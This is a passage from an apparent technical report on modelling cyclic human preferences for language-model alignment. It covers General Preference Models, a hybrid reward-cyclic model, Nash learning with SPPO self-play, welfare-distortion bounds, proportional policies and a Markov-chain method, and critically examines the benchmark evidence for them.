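Two dimensions are enough to represent any set of log-odds among three responses, and eight are enough for nine. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (*r*, 1), so the score reduces to *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*. These vectors all lie on one side of a line through the origin, so they cannot form a cycle.

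### A response that beats a whole cycle

Suppose three flawed answers, A, B and C, form a cycle, and a fourth, correct answer D beats all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a two-dimensional General Preference Model cannot represent these preferences. In that model, D beats only the responses within the half-circle that starts at D's angle, so A, B and C would all have to lie there. Within a half-circle, each response beats those after it, so A, B and C would form a ranking instead of a cycle.

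Four dimensions solve the problem. The first two represent the cycle among A, B and C, with D at the origin. The other two determine D's comparisons with them, with A, B and C at a single point and D a quarter-turn behind it.

The theorem also states that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle has no response that beats all its members. The proof establishes this only when the cycle's members are placed at the same angles in every pair of dimensions. The model could instead fit the same cycle into two dimensions and use the rest for D, as in the construction above. D can still beat only responses on one side of a plane through the origin, because its score is a linear function of its opponent's vector. If a complicated table of preferences uses every dimension, its vectors may surround the origin, and then no response can beat them all.

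The paper's remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward to the product:

$$s(i,j)=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^{\top}Wv_j.$$

Since the model scales every vector to length 1, the second term is bounded for a given prompt, and a large enough reward for D outweighs any cycle. In practice the model also clips the reward to a fixed range, which limits how strong a cycle D's reward can outweigh.

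The formula resembles the split into scores and cycles from earlier in the report, applied to log-odds, but it matches that split only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as a single vector, so the supposedly cyclic term also affected the ranking. To get the true split for one prompt, a developer can average each response's second term over all the responses and move that average into the response's reward.

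The researchers tested the models on artificial data with a three-response cycle and a fourth response that beat all three. A ranking can get at most five of the six pairs right. The two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts. The hybrid learned to recognise the dominant response faster than the four-dimensional version did and finished with higher accuracy. This is good evidence that the hybrid can represent cycles in the data.

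### Training a policy without a reward

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates the chance that people prefer the first policy's response:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

The goal is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this policy is a maximal lottery when there is no penalty for diverging from the base model. Liu and colleagues show that when there is no Condorcet winner, the policy mixes several responses, at least three if there are no ties.

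A language model can produce far too many responses for linear programming to find this lottery, so developers use self-play, in which the policy competes against its own current version. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Yue Wu and colleagues, each round applies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

Here *P*(*y* ≻ *π<sub>t</sub>*) is the chance that *y* beats a response drawn from the current policy, and *η* sets the step size. The developer estimates that chance by comparing *y* with a few sampled responses.

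The votes of the seven people in the colour example form a majority cycle. Red beats green and blue beats red, each by five votes to two, and green beats blue by four to three. The table starts from an even split and uses *η* = 10.

| Round | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| 9 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| 13 | 91% | 3% | 6% |
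| Average, start to round 15 | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| Maximal lottery | 14% | 43% | 43% |

The first round follows the Borda order, because an even split makes every response an equally likely opponent. Once blue dominates, green gains by beating it, and then red gains by beating green. The policy never settles. If *p* is a lottery that gives every response some probability, as it does here, its distance from the policy changes in each round by

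$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_t)=\log\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,(P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2)}.$$

The exponents average to zero under *π<sub>t</sub>* because a policy ties with itself. The exponential function is convex, so the sum is at least 1 and the distance never shrinks.

The average policy over many rounds does approach the lottery, provided the steps are small. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for its own version of SPPO, the average policy's remaining disadvantage after *T* rounds is of order 1/√*T*. To use that guarantee, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each reply. In its experiments, the paper instead evaluates the model from each of three rounds separately, and the theorem does not cover these individual models.

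A permanent penalty for leaving the base model can stop the circling. If *τ* is the strength of the penalty, a simple update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi_t)/\tau}.$$

With an even base model and *τ* = 0.2, the policy for the seven people settles within a few rounds at 29 per cent red, 29 per cent green and 42 per cent blue. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that this update converges if scores can reproduce every preference share with an error below *τ*. The best scores for the seven people have a largest error of 1/6, so the update is guaranteed to converge for any *τ* above 1/6.

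With a weaker penalty, the equilibrium is closer to the lottery but harder to find. Known methods with a comparable guarantee add a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. The developer must then sample from a geometric mixture of the previous policy and the base model, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling the result. Sampling from it exactly is impractical for a language model, and Munos and colleagues use an approximation.

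### What the hybrid model's results show

The researchers trained preference models on top of two small language models, Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and first tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of several answers. The best hybrid built on Gemma scored 57.63 per cent, 1.23 points above the four-dimensional General Preference Model and 1.70 above Bradley–Terry. With Llama, the best hybrid scored 0.85 points above Bradley–Terry.

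They then used the preference models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds. The table gives the results with the Gemma-based preference models. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard is a similar comparison against an early GPT-4 on difficult prompts.

| Preference model and training | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
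|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 33.13 | 29.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 55.93 | 40.08 | 40.9 |
| General Preference Model (four dimensions), SPPO | 56.40 | 40.25 | 42.1 |
| Hybrid (four dimensions plus reward), SPPO | 57.12 | 43.00 | 43.6 |
| The same hybrid, changing weights | 57.12 | 44.75 | 46.8 |

The hybrid did best on all three benchmarks, but none of them can show whether it captured cycles. Most of RewardBench 2 has a fixed correct answer for each prompt, and a scalar reward could score 100 per cent on such questions by ranking that answer first. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a fixed opponent, so each response's chance of winning can serve as a scalar reward, and the best policy maximises it.

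The hybrid may instead have gained from its extra parameters or from details of its design. When the researchers used a constant in place of the part that adjusts the cyclic term to each prompt, the best Gemma hybrid lost 1.14 points, almost its whole lead over the General Preference Model. The same change raised one Llama version's score by 0.37 points. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of a one-point difference is due to chance. They also cite the hybrid's lead on questions with several acceptable answers as support for its structure. The percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid leads the best alternative by one question for each base model.

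The policy results raise a further doubt. The Llama-based hybrid scored about 14 points higher than the Gemma-based one on RewardBench 2, yet the policy trained with it was worse, scoring 41.90 on AlpacaEval and 44.7 on Arena-Hard. Those scores were only 1.3 and 1.0 points higher, respectively, than with Bradley–Terry. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy scored 7.86 out of 10, below the 8.07 of the model before this training.

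The best of several training schedules tried with the Llama-based hybrid also made fairly little use of the cyclic part. It changes the weights on the two parts of the score from round to round, and it ignores the cyclic part completely in the first round.

| Weight on reward, rounds 1 to 3 | Weight on cyclic part, rounds 1 to 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90 |
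| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62 |
| 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15 |
| 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66 |

In the third row, training pushed the policy against the cyclic part in every round, and the score was less than half a point lower than with equal weights. The larger weight on the reward may have offset some of the loss, but if the cycle had mattered to the judge, the score should have dropped further. The model in the last row still scores more than five points above the untrained model, although its first round used only the cyclic part. This again suggests that the cyclic part contains a good deal of ordinary ranking.

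Two further experiments would be more informative. The first would replace the cyclic term with a second scalar reward that has the same number of parameters but cannot represent a cycle. If the gain remained, modelling cycles would not be the reason for it. The second would collect, for three or more responses per prompt, several human votes on every pair, then test whether the hybrid predicts held-out votes better than a scalar reward does. This experiment would have to average over both screen positions, because otherwise the hybrid could score higher by learning a layout bias.

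### Guarantees about average welfare

Another argument for Nash learning is theoretical and concerns how much people benefit on average, rather than how well a model predicts cycles. Halpern and colleagues describe results that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang published in 2025. The results assume that each annotator has a reward between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward difference multiplied by *κ*. When *κ* is large, people rarely choose the response they value less. A method's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of its policy, in the worst case that fits the data.

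A two-response example shows where the loss comes from. Let *κ* be 10. Five per cent of annotators value the first response at 1 and the second at 0. The other 95 per cent value the first at 0 and the second at 0.011, so they choose the second only slightly more often than the first. The second response gets 50.1 per cent of the votes, and both reward training and Nash learning pick it if there is no penalty. But the first response has an average reward of 0.050, nearly five times the second's average of about 0.010.

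Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that for large *κ*, a maximal lottery's distortion is at most about *κ*/2. No method that uses only one anonymous comparison per annotator can guarantee lower distortion. Reward training without a penalty for moving away from the base model picks the Borda winner, and its worst-case distortion is at least about *κ* and at most on the order of *κ*². Nash learning keeps its guarantee when this penalty is added, provided its policy is compared with policies that stay at least as close to the base model.

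This is a better argument for Nash learning than the benchmark scores, though a narrow one. The bounds describe the worst case, which for reward training includes an unfavourable choice of pairs to compare. A developer can partly fix that by changing how pairs are sampled. The bounds don't show that Nash learning gives higher welfare on typical data. They also assume that every annotator has a reward for each response, so any cycles come from pooling and not from individuals with cyclic preferences.

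### Giving each group its share

A maximal lottery mixes responses to avoid being beaten, and the mix may not represent everyone. In the simplest example, from *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), slightly more than half of people prefer the first of two responses. Unpenalised Nash learning then always produces the first, as reward training does. If a tiny shift in opinion gives the second a majority, Nash learning switches entirely to that response. Munos and colleagues found a gradual change in their example with three types of people, but that depended on the cycle.

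Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Their main axiom requires the probability to be at least some positive fraction *α* of that share, where *α* may depend on the population. Another axiom limits manipulation by requiring that a group with share *w* cannot push its favourite's probability above *γ*<sub>1</sub>*w* + *γ*<sub>2</sub> by misreporting its preferences, where the two constants add to 1. Only a group containing everyone could then be sure of getting its favourite. Maximal lotteries and the Borda rule violate both axioms.

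Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, which requires that a response's probability never falls when people rank it higher. In an earlier example, raising red's margin over green from 3 to 5 cut red's probability from 1/7 to 1/9.

Picking a person at random and giving their favourite response would satisfy these axioms perfectly. But, as with plurality voting, this requires knowing how many people favour each response, and pairwise data may not be enough to determine that. Kim and colleagues therefore find the set of first-place shares compatible with the data and choose a policy close to that set.

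Sometimes the data determine the first-place shares exactly. Anyone who ranks red first prefers it to every other colour, so red's first-place share can't exceed its lowest share of the vote against any rival. For the seven people, this gives limits of 2/7 for red, 2/7 for green and 3/7 for blue. The limits add up to 1, so they must be the actual shares.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
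| Share ranking it first | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| Maximal lottery | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

The lottery gives red half its proportional share and green one and a half times its share. With the original five people, a proportional policy would answer red 40 per cent of the time, while the lottery would never answer red. Someone who wants to preserve minority preferences therefore has more reason to choose the proportional method than Nash learning.

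A drawback of proportionality is that it depends only on first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second need not get any probability, however acceptable it is. If 5 per cent of annotators prefer detailed instructions for something dangerous, a strictly proportional policy would give those instructions in one reply out of twenty. Proportionality suits matters of taste, but it needs separate limits on harmful answers. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that moves the policy gradually towards the Condorcet winner, so a developer can give up some proportionality for majority support.

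### Moving from one response to the next

Koriyama and Liang propose replacing the game with a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Start with a response *x* from the base model, then draw the next response *y* with probability

$$T(x\to y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{\sum_z \pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,e^{U(x,z)}},$$

where *U*(*x*, *y*) is larger the more people prefer *y* to *x*. After many steps, the chain visits each response at a stable rate, and those rates are the aligned policy. If differences between scores explain *U* completely, the result is the usual formula for reward training.

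For the seven people, setting *U* to (preference share − 0.5) / 0.2 gives 31 per cent red, 29 per cent green and 40 per cent blue. Nash learning with the matching penalty gave 29, 29 and 42. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, the two methods agree closely, the first round of either is approximately reward training on average preferences, and the second round already includes the main effect of the cycle. A developer who can run only two rounds may therefore lose little if the cycles are weak.

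The chain always converges, and the developer has to build only one sampler, which takes a response and proposes an alternative. The same sampler could also serve a user who keeps asking for another answer. In the balanced three-group cycle, a user who draws responses independently at random needs three draws on average to find their favourite. If each new answer is the one most people prefer to the last, the average falls to two. But drawing at random without repeating an answer also takes two on average, so this example is no evidence that the preference information helps. The paper gives general conditions under which a chain reaches a desired set of answers sooner, but its results are theoretical, and it leaves a language-model implementation to future work.

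### Costs and sensitivity to errors

Randomised answers are the most visible drawback. With the unpenalised lottery, one in seven replies to the seven people would be red, although five of them prefer blue. A user who asks twice may get contradictory recommendations, which is harmless for colours but not for medical advice. Ordinary language models also sample their answers, but reward training with a weak penalty makes them nearly deterministic. A maximal lottery stays random however long training continues.

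Nash learning also needs more computation. In each round of the hybrid experiments, the policy generated five responses to every prompt, and the preference model compared them. A vector model needs only five runs per prompt because it processes each response once, whereas a network that takes pairs as input would need 20 to cover both orders.

The lottery is most fragile when a majority is narrow. In the seven-person example, green beats blue by four votes to three. If one of those four votes is wrong, blue really beats green by four to three and is the Condorcet winner.

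| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, green beats blue 4–3 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Lottery, blue beats green 4–3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With penalty *τ* = 0.2, green beats blue 4–3 | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| With penalty *τ* = 0.2, blue beats green 4–3 | 26% | 22% | 51% |

The Borda order is blue, red, green in both cases, so a single score is less sensitive to the error here. If the top Borda scores were close, though, unpenalised reward training would also jump from one answer to another.

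The penalty limits the jump. Koriyama and Liang prove that for both penalised Nash learning and their Markov chain, the policy changes by at most a constant times the largest error in *U*. Since *U* is the preference share divided by *τ*, halving the penalty doubles the error in *U* that results from a given error in the preference share, and the constant can grow as well. A stronger penalty makes the policy more stable but keeps it closer to the base model.

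The bound depends on the largest error over all pairs, and preference models will make their largest errors on pairs that annotators never compared. When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the model has to infer any cycle among responses to the same prompt from comparisons on other prompts. Before training a policy on such a cycle, a developer should collect votes on every pair in it, starting with the closest pairs.
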